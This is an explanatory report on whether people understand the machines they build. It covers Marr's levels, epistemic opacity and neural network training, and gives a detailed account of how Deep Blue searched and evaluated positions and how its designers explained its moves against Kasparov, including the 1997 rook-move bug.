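# Can people understand the machines they build? Chess engines and neural networks

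## What does it mean to understand a machine?

People build machines whose behaviour they cannot fully follow. Chess engines, the computer programs that choose chess moves, are an old and well-documented example. An engine's programmers have its complete code, can stop it at any step and can read every number in the computer's memory, yet they may still be unable to say why it played a particular move. The makers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played two matches against the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, faced this difficulty. In Scientific American's interview *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an IBM spokesperson suggested that the team explain some of the computer's moves. The designer Murray Campbell replied that this was hard because the moves came from a search of about 20 billion moves.

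The puzzle is clearer with neural networks, the trained systems behind most current artificial intelligence. McNeill (2022) writes in *Interpreting opacity* that we know everything that goes on inside these networks, and that their designers also know the training data and the design decisions. Yet leading designers call their own systems uninterpretable or opaque. Both statements seem true, which suggests that people use "know" and "understand" to mean more than one thing.

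This report is about whether people understand such machines. Whether the machines understand chess, or anything else, is a separate dispute, and settling one would not settle the other.

### Four senses of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a machine may be claiming any of four things:

- They know how its makers produced it: the parts, the design decisions and, for a trained system, the data and the training method.
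- They know the algorithm it runs, meaning the step-by-step procedure that turns its inputs into its outputs.
- They can give the reasons for one particular output, such as why the engine played this move and not that one.
- They can predict its outputs, and can also predict how those outputs would differ if somebody changed the machine.

Predicting what a machine will do, knowing how it was made and knowing how it works are different kinds of understanding, and a person can have one without the others. A schoolchild who knows the times tables can predict that a pocket calculator will show 56 for 7 × 8 without knowing what the chip does. The factory manager knows how the calculator was made but may know no more than the child about how it finds square roots. An engineer who knows the square-root procedure still cannot give the root of 7,331 to eight digits without carrying out the procedure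 herself, which is closer to duplicating the calculator's work than to predicting its answer.

A child who usually predicts a calculator's answers correctly from memory of past ones would expect dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying the result by 3 to give 1. A calculator with an eight-digit display shows 0.9999999. Anyone who notices that the machine cut off the endless row of threes after seven decimals can explain this answer completely without knowing how the chip multiplies. They can also predict that a ten-digit calculator would show more nines but still not reach 1. The child cannot work that out from remembered answers, so a good record of predicting a machine's outputs does not guarantee an understanding of how changing the machine would affect them.

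Philosophers who write about mechanisms put a lot of weight on intervention, which means altering a system piece by piece to find out what each part contributes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe it as central to explaining how a system works. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), discussing networks that forecast the results of experiments, treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. That claim is about understanding nature. Prediction may not even be necessary for understanding machines, at least if it means knowing the answer without running the procedure. An engineer can know exactly how a calculator finds square roots without knowing the square root of 7,331.

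### Marr's three levels

The standard way to describe the gap between knowing a machine's parts and knowing its procedure comes from the study of the brain. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information. The computational level is what the system does and why. The algorithmic level is how the system does it, including the representations it uses and the procedure that operates on them. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Marr's usual example was a cash register. The Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarize its computational level as the theory of addition, its algorithmic level as the schoolbook method of adding the last digits first and carrying, and its implementation level as wires and transistors. Marr's 1976 working paper, *From Computational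 Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, has four levels, with an extra one between the algorithm and the hardware for the particular mechanisms to which the algorithm is tied.

A hand-written chess program can be described at three levels. At the computational level, it takes a legal position and returns a legal move, with the aim of winning or, failing that, drawing. At the algorithmic level, it might store the piece on each of the 64 squares in a table and search moves and replies to a depth of four plies, or single moves by one player. At the end of each line of play, a scoring rule counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The program then plays the move that secures the best score against the best replies. The implementation level consists of the source code, in a language such as C++, the machine code compiled from it, and the processor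 that runs it.

An opponent who wants to beat this program needs the middle description, because it includes the four-ply search limit. Knowing that the program plays chess, or how its processor is wired, would not help him. He can offer a pawn whose capture loses the program its queen on the sixth ply, and the program will probably take it because a four-ply search finds only the extra pawn. A different algorithm for the same task, on the same processor, would have different weaknesses.

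Marr observed that algorithms for the same task tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits, so their failures are evidence about which algorithm is at work. He used such evidence in his own research. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio had correctly described the task of matching the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception convinced him that the brain does not use the first algorithm they proposed for it.

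Marr nevertheless thought the computational level the most important. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without the aerodynamics that explains them. In chess, a full account at this level would cover both what counts as winning, which the rules define, and what makes a position in the middle of a game good, which they don't. A programmer can write a scoring rule that works without having much of a theory of why it works. Marr complained that people in early artificial intelligence research mistook a program that performed a task for a theory of the task. Often the only way to find out whether such a program would handle a given case was to run it.

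### Opaque to whom, and when?

Marr's levels sort out what there is to know about a machine. Who knows it is another matter, and here philosophers usually start from a definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Take a person X and a time t. A process is epistemically opaque to X at t exactly when it has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.)

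Opacity in this sense is a relation between a machine and a person. The four-ply chess program is opaque to most of its users and transparent to its author. After five years without notes, it may be opaque to its author too, until he spends an afternoon with the code. Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

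Much depends on what counts as "relevant", which Humphreys lets vary with the kind of process. One mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. For machines, what is relevant depends on the kind of understanding someone wants. The voltage on a certain wire matters to a repair technician, but not to someone who wants to know why a chess engine retreated its queen.

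In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel objects to Humphreys's appeal to speed. Creel points out that even the simplest sum on a modern computer goes by too fast for anyone to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards from the code and the log. The real obstacle is size. Checking every step of a long computation could take more than a lifetime, and a reader who finished might still not see how the steps combined to produce the result. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and no one could tell from the tape where to look for turbulence or temperature. A complete log of Deep Blue's search would present much the same problem.

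Creel proposes splitting transparency into knowledge of which algorithm a program runs, how the code implements that algorithm, and what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data. She argues that having one of these does not guarantee having another, and her examples are persuasive partly because people wrote all the code in them. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about. Even when the code is correct, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the program will not reveal it.

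### Neural networks and their training

Unlike a hand-written program, whose algorithm may be hard to recover from the code, a neural network has no algorithm that somebody put there.

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small ones, called units or artificial neurons. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. In the perceptron, an early design from 1958, the rule is to output 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A perceptron with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, it computes "or". The wiring is the same in both cases, so the numbers determine what the unit does.

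Larger networks arrange their units in layers, each of which feeds the next. Buijsman and Durán (2024) write in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that networks typically have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions. The weights stay fixed after training. The numbers that the units produce while the network processes an input are called activations, and these change with each input, such as a new chess position.

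Training is the process that sets the weights. It usually starts from random values. The training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one and measures the error. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent, and in symbols each weight *w* is replaced by

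*w* − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*),

where *η* is a small step size.

A network with a single weight illustrates the whole process. Its output is *w* times its input, and its only training example has input 2 and desired output 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.8, to 1.8, and the output to 3.6. The next step raises the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3.

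The programmer wrote the rule for changing *w*, but training produced the value 3. With one weight this hardly matters, because anyone can see that the finished network triples its input. With millions of weights, nobody can tell what the network does just by looking at them. Reading the training program doesn't help either, because the same program produces a network that does something else when it is given different examples. The programmer who wrote the four-ply chess program typed in that a rook is worth 5, but someone writing a training program doesn't need to enter a value for rooks. If the finished network contains anything like such a value, somebody has to find it among the weights.

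Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides a network's learning from the algorithm the network ends up with. She grants that a person with the input and the weights could trace every unit's response, at least in a smaller network, and so arrive at the output. But that person still would not know why the network classified an image correctly, or how much each unit had contributed. For the same reason, Millière and Buckner reject redescribing a language model as matrix multiplication (arithmetic on tables of numbers). The description is accurate, but it does not identify the mechanism that the arithmetic carries out.

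*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes neural networks as grown, not built, and compares the people who study them to natural scientists facing a phenomenon they did not design. The metaphor is a little too strong, because people choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, all of which limit what can grow. Some researchers go further and argue that the people who designed and built the networks already understand them. The builders plainly know how they made the networks, but researchers dispute how much else that knowledge lets them understand.

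### Two meanings of "grok"

Programmers use "grok" to mean understanding something thoroughly and intuitively. Robert Heinlein coined the word in his 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* gives his meaning as understanding a thing "so thoroughly that the observer becomes a part of the process being observed".

In January 2022 researchers at OpenAI borrowed the word, using "grokking" to name a sudden improvement in a neural network. A small network that had merely memorised its training examples began, after far more training than usual, to get new examples right as well. The term describes the network's test scores and does not imply that any person groks the network. The researchers did not claim to grok it, and, as Quanta Magazine notes, they reported the jump without explaining what procedure the network had found.

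## How did Deep Blue choose a move, and what did its numbers mean?

Deep Blue is a popular example of a machine that people fully understood. In the New York Times Magazine article *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem* (2026), the journalist Oliver Whang writes of Deep Blue and the programmed computers before it, "There was no mystery around what was going on inside them." He contrasts them with neural networks, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) repeats the contrast on his technology blog.

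In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in the program and every number it generated while running. They say the engineers could also have predicted "with some confidence" how changing a number would change what the program did.

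Deep Blue's designers published enough about the machine for others to check this. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the version that beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Hsu (1999), who designed its chess chips, explains in an article for engineers how they worked.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

Deep Blue's basic method goes back to a scheme that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Like the four-ply program described earlier, such a program searches to some depth and scores the position at the end of each line, using a rule called the evaluation function. It then works backwards from these scores by a rule called minimax. It takes the highest available score on the computer's turn and the lowest on the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the computer.

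Suppose the computer has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The scores below are made up and measured in pawns. A positive score is good for the computer.

| Computer's move | Scores after the three replies | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rook move | +3, +1, +2 | +1 |
| Bishop move | 0, +5, +4 | 0 |
| Queen move | +2, +6, −8 | −8 |

Minimax selects the rook move. The queen move leads to the best score in the table, +6, but only if the opponent overlooks that he can take the queen.

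Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. The program scores all three replies to the rook move and finds that the move is worth +1. The first reply to the bishop move scores 0. The opponent can therefore hold the bishop move to 0 or less, so it can't beat the rook move, and the program skips the other two replies. The queen move isn't ruled out until its third reply, so the program scores seven of the nine positions in total.

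The number of positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it looks at moves. If it had looked at the capture of the queen first when it examined the queen move, it would have needed to score only five positions. If it had examined the queen move first, then the bishop move and then the rook move, it would have scored all nine.

If alpha-beta searches the best moves first, it has to examine only about the square root of the number of positions that plain minimax would, so a program can search roughly twice as deep. Hsu estimates that for a machine searching close to 40 billion positions per move, alpha-beta made the search up to 40 billion times faster. There is no speed-up if the worst moves come first. Deep Blue's chips therefore generated captures before other moves, starting with captures of the most valuable pieces by the least valuable ones. In the example, that rule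 would put the capture of the queen first.

A program that stops searching at a fixed depth can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. If the last move it examines is its queen taking a protected pawn, it appears to be a pawn ahead, although it is about to lose the queen. Chess programs therefore search beyond the limit, considering only captures, until one side has none left or does better by declining to make one. This is called quiescence search, and Deep Blue's version also included some checks. Hsu cites an early measurement in which quiescence search was worth as much as four extra plies. It usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, whereas four extra plies can multiply it by a thousand.

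### Searching further along forcing lines

Campbell and his colleagues also wanted Deep Blue to search some lines much more deeply than others, partly because Deep Thought, an earlier machine, had lost a correspondence game to the chess player Mike Valvo. It was clear to them that Valvo had searched significantly deeper than the machine. They decided that Deep Blue should search every line to a reasonable minimum depth, to guard against simple errors, and spend the rest of its effort on lines in which one side keeps forcing the other's replies.

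The program did this by keeping a credit account for each side. A side earned credit when one of its moves was much better than the alternatives, which is roughly what a chess player means by a forced move. A side could also earn credit for having only one legal move or facing a serious threat. To detect threats, the program let one side pass and checked whether that side then quickly lost something.

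Credit came in quarters of a ply. When a side's credit reached two plies, the program turned the excess into extra depth and rounded up, so a credit of 2.5 added one ply and a credit of 3.25 added two. The program then subtracted the same amount from the other side's credit, or all of that credit if there was less. A single check therefore changed little, but a series of checks and forced replies kept deepening the search. The designers kept a separate account for each side because both sides may have forced moves in a line of best play. With one shared account, such a line could keep gaining extensions, and the search would grow too large to manage.

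In three minutes Deep Blue searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies, which its designers call the full-width depth. Hsu says it searched forcing lines to about 40 plies in the 1997 match. Whang's statement that the computer looked up to 12 moves ahead therefore describes the minimum depth better than the maximum.

Campbell and colleagues also tested how the extensions behaved by running Deep Blue Jr., a version with a single main processor and 24 chips, on two positions from the 1997 match. One contained forcing tactical lines. They picked the other because nobody would normally consider it tactical. They estimated that a search with a basic depth of 12 plies reached between 29 and 39 plies in the tactical position and between 30 and 40 in the quiet one. They concluded that the quiet position was "rather tactical after all". Although they had written every rule for awarding credit,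 they found out how those rules would treat this position by running the program.

### Software and 480 chips

The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. In Hsu's description of a 12-ply search, one processor, the master, searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched those positions for another four plies, again multiplying the number by about a thousand. The chips did the last four plies and the quiescence search.

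The software handled less than one per cent of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth, so the designers could put their most complicated extension rules in the software without slowing the machine down. The chips were simple, and each searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position.

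The whole machine searched about 100 million positions a second when there were long forcing lines and close to 200 million in quieter positions. In searches longer than a minute during the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million. At that rate it would search about 23 billion positions in three minutes, close to the 20 billion that Campbell mentioned when he explained why its moves were hard to account for.

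The chips evaluated positions in hardware, so the designers could change the value of a feature at any time but had to make a new chip to add one. They made a new chip between the two matches with Kasparov, increasing the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. They added some of these features to address specific problems they had seen in the 1996 match or in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

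### The evaluation function

Deep Blue's evaluation function was essentially a sum:

score = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + …,

with one value *v* for each feature that the chip found in the position. (Chess programmers also call these values weights.) A chip could recognise about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, and others combined several facts about the position.

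Deep Blue stored the values in 54 small memory units called registers and in tables with 8,096 entries, for a total of 8,150 adjustable parameters. There were slightly more parameters than features because some entries described situations that can't arise, such as a pawn on its own side's first row, and others controlled how the chip worked.

Many of the values varied, some of them with the number of pieces left on the board. King safety, for example, counted for a lot when most of the pieces remained and for almost nothing in an endgame. It also had its own complicated formula. Before a player had castled (the move that takes the king towards one side for safety), the chip calculated how safe the king would be on the left, on the right and in the centre. It then combined the three results according to how easy it was to castle each way and how the three places ranked for safety.

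### One table in detail: rooks on files

Campbell and colleagues explain one table fully, the one for rooks on files. Files are the board's columns, labelled a to h. Rooks move in straight lines, so a rook is usually stronger when no pawns block its file. For each file, the chip looked up one value for White's rooks and one for Black's, using five facts to select the entry.

| Fact about the file | Possibilities | Number |
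|---|---|---|
| Enemy pawn on the file | present or absent | 2 |
| Blockage | four kinds | 4 |
| Own pawn on the file | present or absent | 2 |
| Own rooks not behind their own pawns | 0, 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Distance from the centre | a or h, b or g, c or f, d or e | 4 |

There are 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, so White's and Black's tables each had 192 entries.

If there was no enemy pawn on the file, the entry for blockage recorded how easily a rook could get into the enemy position. The rook might be able to move safely to one of the two far rows, a knight or bishop protected by a pawn might block its way, or the enemy might guard those rows, either with knights or bishops or with other pieces. If there was an enemy pawn, the entry recorded how solid it was, from unprotected to protected by another pawn, which the designers called "granite".

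Each entry had ten bits in three fields. Six bits held a base value, which went directly into the score. Two bits selected a multiplier for when the players had castled on opposite sides, and the last two selected one for when they had castled on the same side. In the opposite-side field, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 selected multipliers of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The chip used a multiplier only if the file was next to the enemy king. It then multiplied the base value by the selected number and added the result to the king-safety calculation, because an open file beside a king is a good route for an attack.

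Here is an example with invented values. White has castled towards the a-file and Black towards the h-file, so Black's king is on the g-file. White has one rook on the h-file, which has no pawns, and Black's king guards the far end of the file. These facts determine which of White's 192 entries applies. Suppose that entry has a base value of 12 points, an opposite-side field of 1 and a same-side field of 3. The rook adds 12 points directly to White's score. Because the players have castled on opposite sides, the rook also adds 12 × 1.5 = 18 points to the king-safety calculation. If White had castled on the same side as Black, the rook would add only 12 × 0.5 = 6 points to that calculation. As pieces leave the board, the king-safety part shrinks towards zero, but the 12 points added directly to the score stay the same.

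The table also counted a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn as half transparent, and a rook behind it received about half the value of an open file. The idea seems to have come from Benjamin. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalled that Benjamin showed the team that putting a rook on an open file, as beginners' books advise, often leads only to an exchange of rooks, after which having the file has no value. A stronger plan is to bring the rooks up behind a pawn first and open the file later.

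Deep Blue followed such a plan in game 2 of the 1997 match, preparing to double its rooks behind a pawn on the a-file before making the pawn capture that would open the file. The Independent observed that humans know this plan and credited the machine with working it out by calculation. But Campbell and colleagues write that the half-transparent pawn was "of critical importance" in that game. So at least some of the plan was probably human knowledge stored in a table, although the published account doesn't specify which moves the rule affected.

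### Did the engineers know what every number meant?

An engineer could say exactly what the table entry in the invented example stood for: one white rook not behind its own pawns, on the a- or h-file, with no pawns on the file and the far rows guarded by enemy pieces other than knights and bishops. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this, and their contrast with neural networks is fair. Nobody had to run experiments to find out what an entry described, because a person had defined it before the chip existed.

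Deep Blue's designers could also explain the numbers it produced while it ran, even when the same number could mean different things. Each score had a second part that served as a tie-breaker. In a theoretical draw, the tie-breaker could hold the ordinary evaluation of the position. In a draw by repetition, it held the number of moves until the repetition, with a plus sign if the machine was playing for a draw and a minus sign if it was playing to avoid one.

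Deep Blue's engineers sometimes used features for purposes other than their intended ones. Campbell and colleagues explain that they couldn't add features to a finished chip, so they had to do without a new one or build a substitute from existing ones. A value chosen for that reason no longer represents only the feature it is labeled with. Someone reading the table of values wouldn't know this, though the engineer who chose the value would.

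### What value should a number have?

Someone who knows that an entry stands for a certain kind of rook still can't tell from that whether it should be worth 12 points or 20. With perfect play every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and no rule of the game converts a rook on the h-file into a fraction of a pawn. The best value is the one that makes the machine play best, and that depends on the other values and on how deep the search goes.

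Hsu drew the same distinction when he explained why the values were adjustable. He didn't need to know how to play chess well, only whether a feature was important. Someone else could decide later how important it was. The team even changed values between games of the 1997 match.

There were too many values for anyone to set each one separately. Before each search, a program called the evaluation function generator set them based on the position on the board. It tied related values together so that people could adjust them as groups. An engineer could look up any value, but the generator's rules produced many that nobody had chosen individually. The designers also knew that some values would soon be out of date. For example, when the search looked at lines in which the players exchanged queens, some values still suited a board with queens on it. Running the generator again further into the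 search would probably have helped, but doing so took too long.

The team checked some of the values automatically, and the results are the best evidence that the team did not know what all the values should be. One tool adjusted the values of selected features of the 1996 machine step by step to try to improve them. Some values never settled, because changing them made little difference. The designers called these features "noisy" and suspected that they needed more context to be useful. A hypothetical example is a bonus for every rook on an open file, whether or not the enemy guards the far end. The bonus would reward useful and useless rooks alike, so no single value would suit both.

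The noisy features were familiar ones, including piece mobility, king safety and rooks on files, and the team changed all three significantly for the 1997 chip. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the builders hadn't known what a gear did, they wouldn't have put it in the machine. The builders knew what each of these features was for, but several didn't do their job properly, and it took a special tool to find them.

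The other tool dealt with pawn shelter, meaning the pawns that protect a player's own king. It used comparison training, a method that Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, introduced for backgammon. The method learns from an expert's choice between two alternatives. Suppose an expert prefers a position with good pawn shelter to one with a better-placed rook. If the program gives the shelter 10 points and the rook 15, it ranks the positions the wrong way round, and training moves the values until the expert's choice comes out ahead. (These numbers are invented too.)

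When the team applied the method to Deep Blue, they found that the pawn-shelter values they had set by hand were systematically too low. They raised them before the 1997 match, and Campbell and colleagues report "some evidence" that the change improved the machine's play. The engineers had understood exactly what pawn shelter was and had still underrated it. Training also influenced a few of the numbers in this hand-built evaluation function, and later engines would use training on a far larger scale.

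Automatic tuning was not reliably better than tuning by hand. Deep Thought's team had also tuned its values by comparing its evaluations with moves from master games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried to make that approach work for the draughts program Chinook in 1990 but could not match the values they had set by hand. Campbell and colleagues conclude that Deep Blue's tuning, both automatic and manual, was "far from complete".

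### What does a number do to play?

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more modest claim about prediction than about meaning. They say only that the engineers could have predicted the effect of a change with some confidence. This is easy for the score of a single position. If the engineers raised the value of a feature by 10 points, the score of a position with that feature would usually rise by 10, apart from complications such as the king-safety formula.

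The effect on the chosen move is harder to predict, as the small search described earlier shows. The computer played the rook move, worth +1, rather than the bishop move, worth 0. Suppose an engineer adds half a pawn to the value of a feature that appears only in the position that gave the bishop move its score of 0. The bishop move is now worth +0.5, and the computer still plays the rook move. If the engineer adds one and a half pawns instead, the bishop move is worth +1.5, and the computer plays it.

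But suppose the feature also appears in the position where the rook move scored +1. The larger bonus raises that position's score to +2.5, so the opponent does better with the reply that scores +2. The rook move is now worth +2, so the computer plays it after all, though it expects a different reply. To predict this, the engineer must know which of the positions at the ends of the lines contain the feature. The example has nine of these positions, but a three-minute search by Deep Blue had billions.

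The engineers could still predict some of Deep Blue's tendencies from knowledge of a single part of the machine, without tracing a search. Campbell and colleagues note that king safety counted for less as pieces left the board. Exchanging pieces therefore reduced Deep Blue's disadvantage when its own king was the less safe one, which favored exchanges in those positions.

Other effects surprised the team. Hsu writes that chess computers optimise exactly what their programmers tell them to, and sometimes behave strangely as a result, so the team had to include chess knowledge that no chess book covers. Campbell and colleagues describe an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, whose chips couldn't recognise an important type of endgame, in which each side has one bishop and the bishops move on squares of different colours. The team added a software patch, which slowed the machine down and caused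 numerous oddities where the software search handed over to the hardware.

The team therefore learned much of what they knew about such effects from tests. They spent the vast majority of their time between the two Kasparov matches designing, testing and tuning the new evaluation function. In *Deep Blue rediscovered*, the grandmaster Sadler describes visualization software that they built so that Benjamin could analyse positions with Deep Blue Jr.

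Deep Blue's tests were not perfectly repeatable because its search was non-deterministic. Small differences in timing could change which processor received which job, so two searches of the same position could proceed differently. This did not worry the designers much, but they say it made debugging much harder. It also complicated their measurements, particularly in tactical positions. An engineer who changed a value and got a different move could not always be sure from one run that the new value was the cause.

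## Could Deep Blue's makers explain or predict its moves?

In a Scientific American interview, Campbell said that Deep Blue's moves in the first game of the 1996 match came from a search of about 20 billion moves. Kasparov lost that game but won the match 4 to 2. Hsu said in the same interview that the team could see only one line of moves. Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, said that even recording and looking at 20 billion positions was hard, so the computer printed only the principal line of its search.

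Chess programmers call this line the principal variation. It is the sequence of moves if both sides play what the search found to be best for them. In the small search in the previous section, the computer chose between a rook move, a bishop move and a queen move. Its principal variation would be the rook move and the opponent's best reply, with a score of +1. Someone reading the printout would see the moves the computer predicted and the score it gave the result, but not why it rejected the queen move, which could have led to a score of +6. It rejected that move because the opponent could capture the queen, and that capture is not on the printed line.

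An engineer could still find out why Deep Blue rejected the queen move by making that move on the board and letting the machine search again. The new principal variation would start with the queen's capture. But a typical chess position has 30 or more legal moves, and each answer can raise another question, such as why the player could not avoid the capture a move later. The team could explain any one rejection this way, but explaining all of them would mean repeating much of the search by hand.

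Some moves were easier to explain. Tan told the interviewer that when Kasparov was trying to force checkmate at the end of that first game, the computer had calculated every line and was one step ahead, so it could ignore the threat. Nobody needs to see the individual lines to follow this explanation, because the attack failed in all of them.

### A pawn sacrifice in 1996

Kasparov also tried to explain one of the machine's moves from that game. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he describes how Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. He thought it was a "wonderful and extremely human move" and might have played it himself. The move broke up his pawns and opened the board while his king was somewhat exposed. He saw no forced way for the machine to win the pawn back, and he believed that computers, which judge positions mainly by counting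 material, do not give up a pawn for long-term advantages. He concluded that he was facing a new kind of intelligence.

Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated the full six moves needed to win the pawn back, so it had not evaluated the move as a sacrifice.

Kasparov had good reasons for the pawn sacrifice, but they were not why Deep Blue played it. If winning the pawn back had taken 20 moves instead of six, his reasons would still have held, but one factor behind Deep Blue's choice would have been gone. Deep Blue might still have played the move, because its evaluation function also scored pawn structure and king safety. Kasparov's explanation by calculation alone may therefore be a little too simple.

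It was still good enough to help Kasparov predict the machine. He writes that he was reassured once he understood what had happened, and that he exploited the usual weaknesses of computers for the rest of the match. In one game he slightly changed the order of a well-known opening. Deep Blue could not match the new position to its database, so it had to start calculating, and it failed to find a good plan. Kasparov had predicted that its moves would be poor, but not which moves it would play.

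### The rook move in game 1 of 1997

Deep Blue lost the first game of the 1997 rematch, and its last move was strange. Kasparov had two pawns far up the board, and Deep Blue could have held out longer by giving check with a rook. Instead, it moved the rook to the far end of the board, Kasparov advanced a pawn to within one step of becoming a queen, and the game ended. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints grandmaster John Nunn's analysis of the check, in which one line continues for another 15 moves.

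Hsu and Campbell both attribute the rook move to a bug. In a passage from his book *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted by a participant in the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hsu writes that the machine was going to give the check, but a bug made it play the losing move instead. The bug involved how the program handled its thinking time, and it had earlier made Deep Blue Jr. give up a pawn for no reason in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. It had troubled the team for more than a month before Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed it on the night of the rook move.

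The statistician Nate Silver made Campbell's account famous in his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). According to the journalist Klint Finley's summary, Campbell told Silver that the machine could not select a move and picked one at random. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* also describes a safeguard that the developers had installed for such cases. In these versions the machine had failed to choose a move, while in Hsu's version it had already found one and the bug replaced it. Campbell's own words in a radio programme, Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, support Hsu's version. He said that Deep Blue was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible and "at the last second" switched to a completely different one.

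Hsu's version is probably right, since two of the designers tell it in their own words and it fits the earlier failure against Christiansen. It also fully explains the move without any chess reasoning, so anyone who looked for the reason in the position, however deeply, was bound to fail. The principal variation would not have helped either, because it would have started with the check.

### What did the moves do to Kasparov?

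Silver argues that the rook move badly shook Kasparov. According to Boyd (2015), Silver thinks it convinced Kasparov that such counterintuitive play "must be a sign of superior intelligence". In game 2 Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov missed the draw because he thought the machine could not make a mistake that would allow one. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up after game 1 looking for the logic behind the rook move, but he told Foo he did not know whether his theory was true.

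Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no impact on him. Kasparov has an obvious interest in saying so, but his comment at the time supports his denial. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) reports that after winning game 1, Kasparov said the computer had played just as he expected. The bug is well established, but its effect on Kasparov is speculation.

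Greengard says the shock came in game 2, when Kasparov offered a pawn as bait. Computers normally took such pawns, but Deep Blue did not. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes Kasparov as writing after the match that the machine was "showing a very human sense of danger". Nunn, too, was impressed when Deep Blue exchanged pawns on move 36 instead of going after material with its queen. He noted that most computers took the material without hesitation, and wondered whether Deep Blue had declined it because of very deep analysis or some subtle programming.

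Some later retellings confuse the two games. Finley writes that the bug produced a move that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had praised as a refined way "of defending while ahead". Deep Blue was losing when it made the random rook move, so Seirawan must have meant a different move, almost certainly one from game 2.

During the match Kasparov demanded printouts of the machine's analysis, and IBM refused. Hoekenga reports that when Kasparov finally got them, he complained that they listed the lines the computer had considered but not why it chose one. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, posted the record for move 37 of game 2 in the same online discussion, and it supports Kasparov's complaint. Deep Blue could again have gone after pawns with its queen, but this time it moved its bishop.

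| Time spent | Preferred move | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | queen move | 53 |
| 33 seconds | queen move | 55 |
| 182 seconds | bishop move | 37 |

In the last of these searches, the score of the queen move fell to 32, 5 points behind the bishop move. This removes much of the mystery, because it shows that Deep Blue had preferred the queen move for most of its thinking time and dropped it when a deeper search made it look slightly worse. Hyatt ran the position through Crafty, which also began with the queen move and switched to the bishop move within half a minute. He concluded that Kasparov had misjudged the tactics and that the queen move did not win a pawn.

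The record does not show which of Kasparov's replies lowered the queen move's score from 55 to 32. The line printed after 182 seconds begins with the bishop move, so it cannot include a reply to the queen move. The record also does not answer Nunn's question, which was about the previous move.

### Vinge's principle

Yudkowsky has argued that people who build a machine like Deep Blue should not expect to predict its moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website for which he wrote much of the material, sets out the argument. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially enhanced intelligence. An editor told him that nobody could write it. An author can say that a character is a genius, but can't work out what the genius would do without being as clever.

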